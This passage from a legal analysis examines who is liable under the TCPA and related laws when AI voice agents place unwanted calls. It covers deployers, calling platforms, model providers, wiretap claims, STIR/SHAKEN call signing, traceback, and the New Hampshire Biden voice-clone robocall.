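The agent's calls are therefore the deployer's own, and the deployer can't blame the software as if it were a contractor. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay. The decision has no force in a TCPA case, but an American judge would probably be just as skeptical of that argument.

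Treating the agent as a tool is stricter on the deployer than treating it as a contractor. Royal escaped liability on one ground because its telemarketers had no authority to make unlawful calls. A deployer can't say that its software exceeded its authority. If the roofer runs its own agent and tells it to call only people who have consented, but it calls a woman who hasn't, the roofer has still called her. The Restatement was written before language models, and a deployer could argue that software able to interpret instructions and choose whom to call is more like a telemarketer than a machine. But a program, unlike a telemarketer, can't be sued, so if the agent were treated as a contractor acting outside its authority, the woman would have nobody left to sue.

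In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) uses agency law to identify problems that arise when people delegate work to AI systems. Someone who tells an AI agent to make a million dollars on a retail website, for example, hasn't specified which methods it may use, when it should ask permission or whether it can pass work to other agents. Kolt argues that monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of handling such problems with people, might not work on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale.

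His argument about monitoring is also a reason not to base a deployer's liability on how closely it controls the agent. Under that test, a deployer that read no transcripts and set no limits could argue that it had no control, while one that supervised every campaign would have created evidence against itself. The law allows some of this with human contractors, who remain liable for their own calls. With software, there would be no contractor to hold liable, and the least careful deployers would benefit most.

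Some scholars have instead compared AI systems to employees, because an employer is liable for what its staff do within the scope of their jobs, even if it has forbidden the act. This approach avoids rewarding businesses for failing to supervise their software, but a court would still have to decide whether a call was within the scope of the software's job. For unlawful calls, it is simpler to treat the software as the deployer's equipment.

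### The companies around the agent

Setting aside the software itself, the question is whether one company acted for another. If the roofer runs its own AI agent, the roofer made the calls itself, so vicarious liability isn't at issue. If a software company runs the AI agent and the roofer subscribes to it, the woman can argue that the software company was the roofer's legal agent. The software company remains liable for any calls it made itself, because a principal's liability doesn't excuse the agent.

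The roofer would probably start with its contract, since after *Jones* a clause forbidding unlawful calls is a good defense to a claim of actual authority. But All American could still call lawfully under the clause in *Jones*, because its telemarketers could dial by hand and speak for themselves. An AI calling service uses an artificial voice on every call, so by paying for the calls the roofer has authorized the voice. Whether the calls are lawful then depends mainly on consent. A manager who knows the agent finds homeowners by searching property records also knows they haven't consented, and a promise to obey the law would then look much like Dish's instructions to its retailer.

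Some of the ten control factors favor the roofer and others count against it. The software company has its own equipment and many customers, and it may charge for each appointment it books, all of which helped Royal. But the roofer may be able to write the agent's opening lines, choose its calling hours, set the number of calls per day and stop the campaign with one click. Royal could do none of that with All American's telemarketers, apart from approving their scripts and threatening to end the contract. The agent also pitches one company's roofs from its first sentence, whereas All American's staff chose a client partway through the call.

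Apparent authority may be the woman's best argument. The agent says it is calling from the roofing company, quotes the company's prices and books her on the company's calendar. It can do these things because the manager connected it to the company's systems. Most of the FCC's examples of apparent authority are present. The agent's own statement that it represents the roofer isn't enough, but she can rely on the access the roofer gave the software company. Her argument would be weaker if the agent had said only that it was calling from "a local contractor" and she had hung up before it named the company.

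Ratification depends on what the manager learns after the calls, and an AI calling service usually gives him more information than a human call center does, since it may send a transcript with every appointment. If several homeowners ask how he got their number, or say they have already asked the company to stop, he has the kind of warning missing in *Kristensen*. If he keeps accepting appointments, the case begins to resemble *Henderson*. Leaving the transcripts unread is a poor defense, because Dish's claim not to have known didn't help it. A careful manager would read a sample each week, stop the campaign when he finds a problem and cancel the sales that came from it.

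Under these arguments, a customer gains little from giving vague instructions. By saying "Book twenty inspections," the roofer may avoid being the maker of the calls, but it is still asking somebody to find it customers by phone, and it still supplies its name and takes the appointments.

The software company might also pass calls to another service when it is busy, or its agent might hire one without approval. If the other service sends generic messages without knowing about the roofer, the roofer can rely on *Kristensen*. But an agent that hands over a sales call will normally have to supply the roofer's name and script, which makes the case more like *Bilek*. A deployer that doesn't want to answer for unknown subcontractors should prevent its agent from hiring any.

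### Suits against businesses that use AI callers

The suits over AI-voice campaigns are recent, and neither of the two described here appears to have produced a ruling on who is liable for the calls.

*Lamb v. Mortgage One Funding* was filed in federal court in Michigan on February 24, 2026. The plaintiff accuses a Michigan mortgage lender of calling mobile phones without consent and using a synthetic or prerecorded voice to pitch refinancing, according to Inman's *Class Action Accuses Lender Of Unsolicited AI-Generated Cold Calls* (2026). The complaint describes a January 2026 call to a Pennsylvania consumer whose number had been on the registry since about May 2023. According to MPA's *Artificial voice cold calls spark class action against mortgage lender*, the voice introduced itself as part of "the Mortgage One Funding rate team" and offered to lower the monthly payment.

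The complaint alleges that the lender made the calls directly or through third parties acting on its behalf. If the lender ran the AI system, the plaintiff doesn't need an agency argument. If a vendor ran it, the greeting helps identify the lender but doesn't prove that the lender authorized the calls, since anyone can program a voice to use a company's name. The plaintiff would then want the vendor's contract, the instructions given to the AI and the records of where its leads went.

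Law360 reported on a July 2026 proposed class action in Texas over AI-generated calls made for mass-tort lawyers. The suit names a law firm and two affiliates, so the court may have to decide which of them ran the campaign and whether that one was acting for the others.

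## Test the claims against calling platforms and model providers

The suits over Mortgage One Funding's calls and the mass-tort campaign name the businesses that wanted the customers. A recipient may prefer to sue the companies that supplied the technology, because they can usually pay and are easier to find than a telemarketer who gives a false name. Plaintiffs sued calling and texting platforms long before AI agents existed, with mixed results.

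### Platforms that carried a customer's campaign

In May 2012 a pet supply store called Rinky Dink received a recorded sales call from Electronic Merchant Systems (EMS), which was looking for merchants who needed credit card processing. EMS had sent the recording through CallFire, an online platform for calling and texting campaigns. The store and a man who had received a similar call on his mobile phone sued both companies under Washington law, and the man also sued under the TCPA.

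In *Rinky Dink, Inc., et al. v. Electronic Merchant Systems* (2015), Judge Coughenour of the federal court in Washington state ruled for CallFire, a calling platform, without a trial. He held that CallFire was a common carrier, a business that carries messages for the public, and that the TCPA does not apply to common carriers. CallFire served all its customers on the same terms, and they designed their own messages. Electronic Merchant Systems (EMS) had written the script, hired an actor to record it, supplied the phone numbers and scheduled the calls. A carrier can still be liable if it is highly involved in unlawful calls, or if it has actual notice of them and doesn't try to stop them.

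The plaintiffs argued that CallFire controlled the timing of the calls because it could deliver them only when the network was available. They cited testimony that Hurricane Sandy had left a network switch under water. Coughenour thought it illogical to conclude that CallFire controlled the calls because a flood could delay them.

CallFire won again that October in *Kauffman v. CallFire, Inc* (2015), in the Southern District of California. David Kauffman had called a toll-free number, apparently for gambling advice, and received texts from The Sports Network, a CallFire customer. Klein Moynihan Turco's *TCPA Class Action Against CallFire Dismissed* explains that customers wrote the message and provided the list of numbers. According to Arent Fox, the law firm that defended CallFire, Kauffman argued that the platform had in effect made the texts itself by carrying them. Judge Huff rejected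 this argument after the parties exchanged evidence.

Another platform, Voiceshot, won on the same ground, and the court found that it had no actual notice because the FCC had never warned it, according to Klein Moynihan Turco's *Voiceshot Found to be Common Carrier Immune from TCPA Liability*. That standard for notice is too strict, because a platform can learn about unlawful calls from recipients' complaints long before a regulator writes to it.

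Owning the number a text comes from doesn't settle who sent it either. Serban received a text from a short code, a brief number that businesses use for texting, owned by the car sales website CarGurus. Manatt's *Car Sales Website Did Not ‘Send’ Text Messages* reports that the judge ruled this ownership did not make CarGurus the sender.

The common carrier defense is weaker now than it was in 2015. Coughenour followed FCC orders that he considered binding, and *McLaughlin* has since freed trial judges from them. He also cited a 1991 Senate report saying the Act was meant to cover whoever initiates a call, not a carrier that merely transmits it, but § 227(b) contains no such exemption. The common carrier label fits texting platforms especially badly, because the FCC decided in 2018 that text messaging is an information service, which federal law does not regulate as common carriage. A platform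 can more safely argue that it did not "make" the call, since a company that only carries a call has not made it in the ordinary sense.

### Platforms accused of doing more

Noah Wick visited a website offering a free product sample, typed in his name and phone number, clicked "Rush My Order" and closed the page. He immediately received a text telling him his order was about to expire. He looked up the number, found Twilio's name and sued the company, which sells software that businesses use to send texts and place calls.

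In *Wick v. Twilio, Inc* (2017), in the same Washington court as *Rinky Dink*, Judge Lasnik rejected Twilio's argument that the FCC had exempted cloud platforms that transmit other people's content. Applying the FCC's 2015 test, he disregarded features of Twilio's software that were not used for Wick's text, such as its ability to generate speech or lists of numbers. The same approach would help a model provider whose model can do far more than it did on a particular call.

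Several of Wick's allegations concerned the text he received. He alleged that Twilio edited customers' messages to get them past phone companies, picked the sending number to mask the source, and paced the messages to stay below the level that triggers spam filters. He also alleged that Twilio bragged that customers had used its platform to spam people, and that it didn't make customers certify that they obeyed the TCPA. Lasnik thought these allegations, if true, could make Twilio the initiator of the text.

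He dismissed the case anyway, because Wick had given his number while placing an order and had therefore consented to a message about it. This part of the ruling is weaker, because a text urging somebody to complete an abandoned purchase looks like advertising, which would have required written consent. Wick appealed, and the National Law Review (2020) recounts the allegations he took to the Ninth Circuit.

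A federal judge in Nevada let a claim against Twilio proceed in *Bauman v. Saxe*. According to Manatt's *Text Broadcaster May Be Liable Under TCPA, Says Nevada Federal Judge*, Bauman alleged that Twilio had knowingly let its customer Saxe send automated texts and had actively helped him get around spam filters. In *Cunningham v Montes*, the owner of an online dialing platform could not end the case before trial because the parties disputed how far he had taken part in his clients' campaigns.

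These rulings only allowed claims to continue, while CallFire won after the evidence was in. The facts also differ. CallFire's customers decided what to send, to whom and when, while the plaintiffs in the other cases alleged that the platforms influenced the campaign or helped it get past phone companies' defenses.

In April 2026 a federal judge in Arizona let part of a case go forward against a convenience store chain and its mobile marketing company over 350 unwanted texts, according to Orrick's *Court rejects argument that Telephone Consumer Protection Act does not cover text* (2026). The plaintiff's number had been on the do-not-call registry since 2004. A supplier that helps run a campaign can expect to be sued alongside the seller.

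An AI calling service would find it harder than CallFire to present itself as a carrier. EMS hired an actor and knew every word he would say, but a language model composes its side of the conversation during the call. Under the TextMe and Glide rulings, however, writing the words matters less than choosing the recipients. Some dialing software shows people a number with their own area code, or switches to a new number once phone companies label the old one as spam. Vendors sell these features as a way to get more calls answered, but the practices resemble what Wick and Bauman complained about.

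### *Lowry v. OpenAI*

William Lowry, a consumer in Virginia, sued OpenAI and Twilio in December 2025 over marketing texts from Fresh Start Group. The suit appears to be the first attempt to make a model provider liable under the TCPA for messages its customers sent. TCPAWorld's *OPENAI LIABLE FOR ROBOCALLS/TEXTS* reports that Lowry claims OpenAI is directly liable and that Fresh Start Group got the sending numbers from Twilio. A brief item in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, *OpenAI faces class action lawsuit over AI robo calls and texts* (2026), adds that OpenAI and Twilio allegedly knew or should have known that their tools were being misused.

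Lowry proposes to represent everyone in the United States whose number was on the do-not-call list and who received a marketing message generated on an OpenAI platform without OpenAI having consent to send it. Almost nobody has given OpenAI consent, because OpenAI isn't selling the products advertised. The class therefore includes people with no claim, such as those who signed up for a shop's texts. They consented to hear from the shop, and its use of an OpenAI model doesn't make the texts unlawful.

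A lawyer who defends these cases and writes TCPAWorld estimates from his own experience that businesses make hundreds of millions of calls and texts a day using OpenAI's models. If one percent were unlawful, he suggests, theoretical damages could reach $1 billion a day. He doesn't expect a court to approve such a broad class, but he thinks the suit might have merit if Lowry can prove that OpenAI knew or should have known about endless violations.

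Proving that would not be enough under the TCPA, which has no general ban on helping someone else make an unlawful call. In *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to assume that a federal statute lets people sue those who aid a violation when Congress hasn't said so. Under the FCC's 2015 test, knowledge counts only as evidence that a supplier was involved enough in a call to be treated as its initiator. Lowry therefore has to connect OpenAI to the sending of these texts. If Fresh Start Group chose the recipients and sent the messages through numbers it got from Twilio, OpenAI supplied at most their wording.

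He can't easily rely on agency law either. Fresh Start Group was selling for itself, not for OpenAI. Even if OpenAI was acting for Fresh Start Group, which is doubtful since it only sold access to a model, an agent is liable only for its own wrongs.

OpenAI can also argue that the do-not-call provision doesn't let people sue over texts. The Seventh Circuit accepted that argument in *Steidinger*, and WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026) describes it as a potentially significant defense for businesses. The decision doesn't bind courts in Virginia, where Lowry lives, or in California, where OpenAI is based. The judge in the Arizona case treated as binding the Ninth Circuit's view that texts are calls.

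The theory that OpenAI itself sent the texts would greatly help plaintiffs, because one text from a roofer and another from a lender would then satisfy the requirement of more than one call from the same entity. That also gives a judge another reason to reject the theory, since it would treat lawful first contacts by unrelated sellers as a single campaign by a company that may not have known about either.

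By early December 2026, the case does not appear to have produced a ruling on any of these questions.

### Substantial assistance under the Telemarketing Sales Rule

The Federal Trade Commission's Telemarketing Sales Rule fits suppliers better than the TCPA does. It forbids anyone to give "substantial assistance or support" to a seller or telemarketer while knowing, or consciously avoiding knowing, that the seller or telemarketer is breaking certain parts of the rule, including the restrictions on prerecorded sales messages and on calling numbers on the Do Not Call Registry. The government has to prove the customer's violation, the supplier's substantial assistance and the supplier's state of mind, but not that the supplier made a call.

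In February 2023 the Justice Department, acting for the commission, sued Stratics Networks, a voicemail service like VoApps, accusing it of assisting debt relief telemarketers. That May, 48 states and the District of Columbia sued Avid Telecom, a voice service provider, under both the Telemarketing Sales Rule and the TCPA. The states linked the company to 24.5 billion illegal robocalls in just over four years, Graham reports in *Telecom company responsible for 24.5 billion illegal robocalls facing multi-state lawsuit*. The Virginia Attorney General's Office said the commission and the Social Security Administration's inspector general helped with the investigation.

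Neither defendant was a model provider, but the rule's wording could cover one. If the commission wrote to a model provider that a named customer was using its voice model to call registered numbers, and the provider kept the account open, the provider would know of the violations and its model would be speaking on every call. A provider that only knows that some of its many customers probably break the rules has a good defense, because the rule concerns what it knows about a particular seller or telemarketer.

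Recipients get little direct benefit from the rule because a private plaintiff needs more than $50,000 in actual damages, which a few sales calls don't cause. The commission and the states therefore bring the cases. The commission also has no authority over common carriers when they act as carriers, so a calling platform might try the argument that worked for CallFire. That argument would be difficult for a service whose software writes and speaks the sales pitch.

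### Wiretap suits

The person on the line can also have a claim against an AI vendor even if the call was welcome. California requires the consent of everyone on a phone call before an outsider can listen in or anyone can record a confidential conversation. People can sue for $5,000 per violation, ten times the TCPA's basic award.

*Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies* concerned an AI assistant that took pizza orders by phone. Under section 631 of California's penal code, a restaurant cannot eavesdrop on a call to itself, so the claim depended on whether its vendor was an outsider. Some judges treat a vendor as an extension of the business unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes. Others treat it as an outsider if it is merely capable of such use. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) reports that Judge Illston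 chose the capability test on August 11, 2025. She let claims proceed under both section 631 and the recording provision, section 632.

A later ruling applied the same test to Invoca, which analyzes businesses' phone calls. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the plaintiff alleged that Invoca could use the data for its own purposes and did so. The judge found that this, together with undisclosed software that detected phrases and sentiment, was enough to allege eavesdropping.

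ConverseNow's assistant answered the customer, so a vendor in its position could argue that it was a party to the conversation and therefore could not have eavesdropped on it. But the customer thought she was speaking to the restaurant. If answering in a client's name were enough to make a vendor a party, callers would lose the law's protection whenever a business replaced its staff with another company's software.

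The roofing company's outgoing calls raise the same issue. If its agent calls a woman in California, the calling platform and the model provider both receive what she says. Under the capability test, a contract that stops them training on her words may be a better defense than evidence that they haven't done so. The company can avoid most of this risk by having the agent tell her at the start that outside companies process and record the call, and giving her a chance to hang up. California law can apply even if the roofer is elsewhere. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the state's supreme court applied it to a broker that recorded calls with California clients at its Georgia office.

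Federal wiretap law protects recipients less because it generally allows interception if one party to the call consents, and it exempts some equipment that businesses use in the ordinary course. In January 2026, a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a claim under the federal act against the calling platform RingCentral and its customer Heartland Dental, Holland & Knight reports. The California legislature passed a bill, SB 690, to limit private suits over website tracking, but it concerns a different section from those in *Taylor*, as Zullo and Knisely explain in *Pixel Tracking Lawsuits Under CIPA Restricted by Passage of California SB 690*.

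### How the supplier's product changes its risk

A company that sells only API access to a model has the best defense under the TCPA because it doesn't supply or dial the numbers. Even if the model suggests which homeowners to call, the customer's software controls whether the calls are made. The provider's main risks are a government case after specific notice and a wiretap claim if its terms let it reuse the audio.

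A hosted voice agent is riskier to sell. The customer buys a package of phone numbers, a voice and dialing software. If the customer uploads a list, schedules the campaign and approves a script, the vendor can compare itself to CallFire, except that the agent improvises the conversation. The comparison is much weaker if the package also finds the leads, decides when to call back or changes numbers to avoid spam labels. Many hosted vendors rent their model from one company and their phone lines from another, so one call can have several suppliers. The hosted vendor is the most likely of them to be liable because it combines the pieces and takes the steps to place the call.

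When a consumer assistant places calls itself, one company fills all of these roles. In 2025 Google began letting people in the United States ask its search engine to phone local businesses about prices. The user sets the goal by naming the service she needs, and the assistant decides which businesses to call and what to say. That looks more like Glide than TextMe. The company would have a better defense if the user selected the businesses first, since Shopkick won because of its users' "affirmative choices", as Orrick's *District Court Finds that Texts Sent Via Mobile App Not Subject to* (2015) describes.

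In the summer of 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that when an AI agent uses a computer system, a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under federal hacking law, according to Techdirt's *Your AI Agent Can't Violate Hacking Law* (2026). Techdirt adds that the hard part is working out which person. The decision supports treating an agent's call as somebody's act, but it doesn't settle whether that is the assistant's user or the company that runs the assistant, because the TCPA uses different verbs.

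The companies behind consumer assistants have other defenses. Asking for a price is not a sales pitch, so the do-not-call rules don't apply. The ban on artificial voices doesn't cover ordinary business landlines, and a business that advertises a mobile number has probably consented to customers' calls. The risk is greater when an assistant phones private individuals, for example if a user asks it to call everyone in town who once listed a piano for sale.

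### Usage policies and monitoring

Suppliers' own rules already forbid much of this conduct. When OpenAI released an interface for building voice agents in October 2024, its policies prohibited developers from using its output to spam or mislead people and required them to make clear that people were dealing with an AI unless that was obvious from the context. Twilio's messaging policy requires senders to get consent and bans attempts to evade spam filters, but Wick and Bauman accused the company of doing the opposite.

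A policy shows that the supplier didn't authorize the calls, but a judge may give it little weight if the supplier never enforces it, as happened to Dish in *Krakauer*. Suppliers may worry that if they enforce a policy by looking for abuse, they will find some and can no longer deny knowing about it.

The plaintiffs in *Rinky Dink* argued that CallFire's fraud detection made it too involved to be a carrier. Coughenour disagreed, because carriers may forbid illegal uses of their services and ordinary phone companies run similar checks. CallFire's terms also required customers to make sure they were obeying the law. Lasnik, by contrast, counted it against Twilio that it allegedly didn't ask customers to promise this.

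Monitoring therefore seems to lower a supplier's risk as long as the supplier acts on what it finds. A supplier that refuses to look can still be liable under the Telemarketing Sales Rule, which treats conscious avoidance as knowledge. A company is most exposed when its system flags a customer every week and its sales staff keep renewing the contract.

Model providers have a harder time spotting unlawful calls than calling platforms do, because a lawful sales call and an unlawful one can have identical transcripts and differ only in the consent record, which the seller holds. A provider can still look for recipients who keep asking how the caller got their number, or for instructions that tell the agent to deny being an AI. Some business customers pay for a service under which the provider keeps none of their data. A provider that agrees to this to protect confidential information is not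 avoiding knowledge within the meaning of the rule, but it would be if it offered the arrangement to a customer it already suspected.

### Whether suppliers should be liable

The best argument for making suppliers liable is that people often have no remedy against the callers themselves, which is the reason the FCC gave for making sellers liable in its Dish ruling. A supplier also earns money from each minute of calling and can stop thousands of calls by closing one account. AI has made it much cheaper to bother strangers, and the companies that lowered the cost could reasonably pay for some of the resulting harm.

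Liability for every unlawful call would nevertheless not suit model providers. Generating a short text costs a fraction of a cent, and the minimum award is $500, so a provider would face ruinous damages for calls made by customers whose consent records it can't see. It would probably ban calling agents or read every customer's conversations, and clinics that phone their patients would lose a useful service. A court would also have to stretch the words "make" and "initiate" to cover a company that doesn't connect to the phone network.

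Suppliers may also invoke section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for information that others provide. That defense suits a platform that plays a customer's recording better than a provider whose model composes its own sentences. It may not help either, because a TCPA plaintiff complains about receiving the call rather than about what the caller said.

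Liability that depends on knowledge, as under the Telemarketing Sales Rule, avoids most of these problems. A supplier would have to act once it learned that a particular customer was breaking the rules, but it would not have to guarantee the conduct of all its customers. The calling platform should carry more of that duty than the model provider, because it can check each number against the do-not-call registry and ask for a consent record before it dials. The platform is also harder to avoid, because a deployer that loses its account with a model provider can run a downloaded model on its own computers, but its agent still needs a phone line.

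## Trace the call through the phone network

A recipient can't sue an unlawful caller, and a calling platform can't cut it off, without knowing who it is. If the agent that phoned the woman about her roof had given a false company name, she would have had little besides the number on her screen to identify the caller. Callers can fake that number too, which is called spoofing. Since 2019, Congress and the FCC have required phone companies to vouch for the numbers their customers display, vet those customers and help trace unlawful calls to their source.

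### How a phone company signs a call

The signing system, STIR/SHAKEN, is named after two sets of technical standards. It works only on networks that use the internet protocol, where each call begins with a short request to the recipient's phone company to set up a connection. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal to tighten the system, describes the steps.

When the roofing company's agent places a call, the originating provider creates a data file. It contains the provider's name, the calling number, and a letter from A to C that shows how much the provider knows about its customer and the customer's right to use that number. The file also records the number called and the time, which makes it hard to reuse on a different call. The provider signs the file with its private key, then attaches it to the message that sets up the call, along with a link to the matching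 public key.

Any phone companies in the middle pass the file along. The terminating provider uses the public key to check who signed the file and whether anyone has changed it. If somebody altered the calling number on the way, the check fails.

A phone company also has to show that it is entitled to sign. The Governance Authority, an industry body, sets the conditions, and iconectiv, the company it chose to administer them, gives approved providers a code. A provider exchanges the code for a digital certificate from one of eleven approved issuers. Certificates expire, so the provider has to keep proving that it is authorized. It may hire another firm to sign its calls, but it must choose the letter itself, and the firm must sign with the provider's certificate.

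The letter is the provider's attestation, and it has three levels:

- **A, or full attestation:** The provider knows the customer and has verified that the customer may use the number.
- **B, or partial attestation:** The provider knows the customer but has not verified the customer's right to the number.
- **C, or gateway attestation:** The provider let the call onto the network but can't vouch for the caller or the number. Calls from abroad often get this level.

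The terminating provider considers the attestation level when deciding how to handle the call. According to the Congressional Research Service, calls with full attestation are more likely to get through, and some phones show a check mark next to them.

Displaying a different number is sometimes lawful. A doctor may call from her own phone and show the clinic's number, and the roofing company's agent may show the company's main office number. But the originating provider should give the roofer's call an A-level attestation only if it has verified that the office number belongs to the roofer.

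### What the signature leaves out

By early 2026, large US carriers had put STIR/SHAKEN on more than 95 percent of their networks, but only about 45 percent of all call traffic was fully signed, the Congressional Research Service reports. Many smaller providers still use older equipment that can't carry the signed file, and calls from abroad cause further gaps. STIR/SHAKEN is partly credited with an 11 percent fall in spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls from 2021 to 2022. The Congressional Research Service adds that the system's effect on total robocalls is hard to measure, because call volumes also change for other reasons.

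Even a perfect system would leave out most of what the woman wants to know, because the signature covers the number but not the speaker, the purpose of the call or her consent. In October 2025 the FCC acknowledged that people often can't tell who is calling even when a call is authenticated. It proposed that providers also send the caller's verified name whenever they pass a full attestation to the recipient's phone.

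A robocaller can also get an A by renting real numbers. State attorneys general warned in 2021 that companies were handing out numbers without checking who wanted them, which gave illegal callers the same anonymity as spoofing. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* sorts signed robocalls by attestation level, using data from well over a hundred of its provider customers. Since robocalls can be signed, a valid signature doesn't prove that a call is lawful. If the roofing company rents its own number, its agent's calls can get an A even if nobody on the list agreed to them.

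Texts have no equivalent authentication system. The FCC declined to require one because it considered the technology too new, although the industry is working on it. Carriers check business senders as an industry practice, but the FCC does not require it. Someone who receives an agent's texts therefore has less evidence of their source than someone who receives its calls.

### The TRACED Act and the list of approved phone companies

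The TRACED Act, which became law on December 30, 2019, required the FCC to mandate STIR/SHAKEN call signing on internet-based networks. Large phone companies had to start signing calls by June 30, 2021, and nearly all the others by the end of 2023. The Act also raised penalties for TCPA violations, gave the government more time to pursue intentional ones, and provided for an industry group to trace suspicious calls.

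Some phone companies got extra time to start signing calls, and the Act required them to run a program against unlawful robocalls in the meantime. In 2021 the FCC opened the Robocall Mitigation Database, a public list where phone companies describe these programs. The FCC has since required every voice service provider to run such a program, whether or not it signs calls. A provider may accept calls directly from another provider only if that company is on the list, so removing a company from the list cuts it off from the network.

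The database has more than 11,000 filings, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), a July proposal for reform. Filers write their own entries, and the FCC has found many of these entries deficient. In December 2024 it ordered 2,411 providers to correct their filings or explain why they should stay in the database. In August 2025 it removed 185 providers that had appeared in traces of suspicious calls, and later that month it removed more than 1,200 others. Since February 2026, providers have had to update changed information within ten days, and the base fine for a false filing is $10,000, according to PolicyRisk's *FCC Fines Robocall Filers Up to $10K for Database Shenanigans* (2026).

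The July proposal would require more information from filers, screen them more strictly and make bad ones easier to remove. Forty-nine state and territorial attorneys general asked the FCC on November 9 to go further. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government to Improve Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) summarizes their comments. They want the FCC to check each filing before the provider can send any calls, and to require evidence that the provider is solvent. They also want providers to disclose related companies and the FCC to publish the past filings of providers it has removed.

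The request for past filings may matter most to a plaintiff. A company that the FCC removes can return under a new name, and old filings would help her show that the same people run both companies. Proof of solvency would help her collect a judgment, although it could also keep out small, honest providers.

### Following a call back to its source

The tracing group that the TRACED Act provided for is the Industry Traceback Group, which a telephone trade association had founded in 2015. It opens a case when complaints, reports from phone companies or law enforcement, or unusual calling patterns suggest an unlawful campaign, rather than monitoring all calls.

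The group starts with the terminating provider and asks which company handed it the call. It then asks that company the same question, and continues until it reaches the originating provider or a company can't answer. The originating provider must then investigate its customer and stop any illegal calls, if necessary by closing the account. The attestation file can speed up the search because it identifies the provider that signed the call.

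Every voice service provider must answer a traceback request within 24 hours. In November 2026 the FCC cut off eight providers that had ignored several requests, and gave all other providers two days from November 13 to stop accepting calls from those eight, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026). The group can also trace texts, but it depends heavily on complaints because texts have no signed file to follow.

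The woman can't order a traceback herself, and a single call about a roof probably won't prompt one. She can file a lawsuit and subpoena her own phone company for the name of the company that delivered the call to it, then subpoena that company, and so on back to the provider where the call originated. She should do this quickly, before the companies delete their records. The search will end at the originating provider's customer, which may be a calling platform or software company rather than the roofer.

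### The cloned Biden voice in New Hampshire

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in a voice like President Biden's. It urged them to save their votes for November. Biden was not on the primary ballot, and his supporters were asking people to write in his name. The caller ID showed the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party who was helping the write-in effort.

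The Industry Traceback Group traced the calls to Lingo Telecom, a voice service provider, which identified its customer as Life Corporation, a Texas company. By February 6 the state attorney general had publicly named Life Corporation. The traceback had found the dialing company in about two weeks, but it could not by itself show who had paid for the calls. The public learned that later in February, after Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, told NBC News that he had made the recording for Steve Kramer, a political consultant.

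Kramer admitted that he commissioned the calls and said he wanted to warn people about the dangers of AI. He had done work for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, but Phillips's campaign denied knowing about the calls. In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which added the ban on deceptive caller ID to § 227. The FCC fined him for using Sullivan's number, so it did not need the ruling on AI voices that it issued after the calls.

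New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved it. They also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, since Biden had not entered the primary and the message never gave Biden's name. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer on every charge. The acquittal did not cancel the FCC's fine, because the agency had applied a different law with a lower standard of proof. Kramer said he would not pay the fine.

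Carpenter cloned the voice with software from ElevenLabs. He said Kramer had paid him $150 and had not told him how he would use the recording. Carpenter does not appear to have faced charges. ElevenLabs suspended the account, and no regulator appears to have penalized the company.

Life Corporation and an affiliate dialed the voters. The state attorney general ordered Life Corporation to stop, citing New Hampshire's law against voter suppression. The FCC had cited the company in 2003 for unlawful prerecorded calls, so a phone company that researched Life Corporation could have found the citation.

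Lingo had not written, recorded or dialed the calls, but it had given them an A-level attestation. That made other phone companies less likely to suspect spoofing, although neither Life Corporation nor Kramer had any right to use Sullivan's number. In May 2024 the FCC proposed fining Lingo $2 million for breaking the STIR/SHAKEN rules. Lingo settled in August for $1 million and agreed to more thoroughly check the information its customers provide. The League of Women Voters and several recipients also sued Kramer, the dialing companies and Lingo in federal court under the Voting Rights Act, the TCPA and state law.

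The calls depended on both ElevenLabs and Lingo, but only Lingo had to pay the FCC. That is because Lingo let the calls onto the phone network and vouched for the number. The network's rules place duties on the company that lets a caller in, whether or not it knows what the caller will say.

If Kramer had rented a New Hampshire number and displayed it, a full attestation could have been correct, and the law on false caller ID would probably not have applied. The FCC could still have pursued him for calling mobile phones in an artificial voice without consent, but the signature would not have indicated a problem.

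### Vetting customers before they call

The FCC's customer rule requires each originating provider to take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep new and renewing customers from making illegal calls, including by knowing who those customers are, but it doesn't specify the steps. A separate rule requires providers to take reasonable steps to ensure that the phone companies sending them calls aren't passing on large volumes of illegal traffic.

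In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026), Carr complained that some originating providers do the bare minimum or less. On April 30, 2026, the FCC proposed more specific duties. Before providing service, originating providers would have to collect and verify a customer's name, physical address, government-issued identification number and an alternate phone number. They would also have to keep the information, check it again later, and ask high-volume or high-risk customers for more. Penalties would depend on the number of calls.

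The FCC also asked whether to protect providers that use effective AI tools to vet customers and prevent illegal calls, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026). The proposal would set a clearer standard than the one Lingo faced, but collecting a name and address would not have stopped Kramer's calls, because Life Corporation was a real company. Lingo needed to check whether its customer was allowed to use Sullivan's number.

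Fifty attorneys general supported the proposal in July but thought the basic details would not be enough to identify malicious callers. In *Reply Comments of Fifty (50) State Attorneys General* (National Association of Attorneys General, 2026), they called originating providers the "principal gatekeepers" of the network. They want providers to learn who owns a business, what it does, how it plans to use the service and whether it has obeyed the law. They also want providers to keep vetting customers after the account opens by watching their calls for warning signs.

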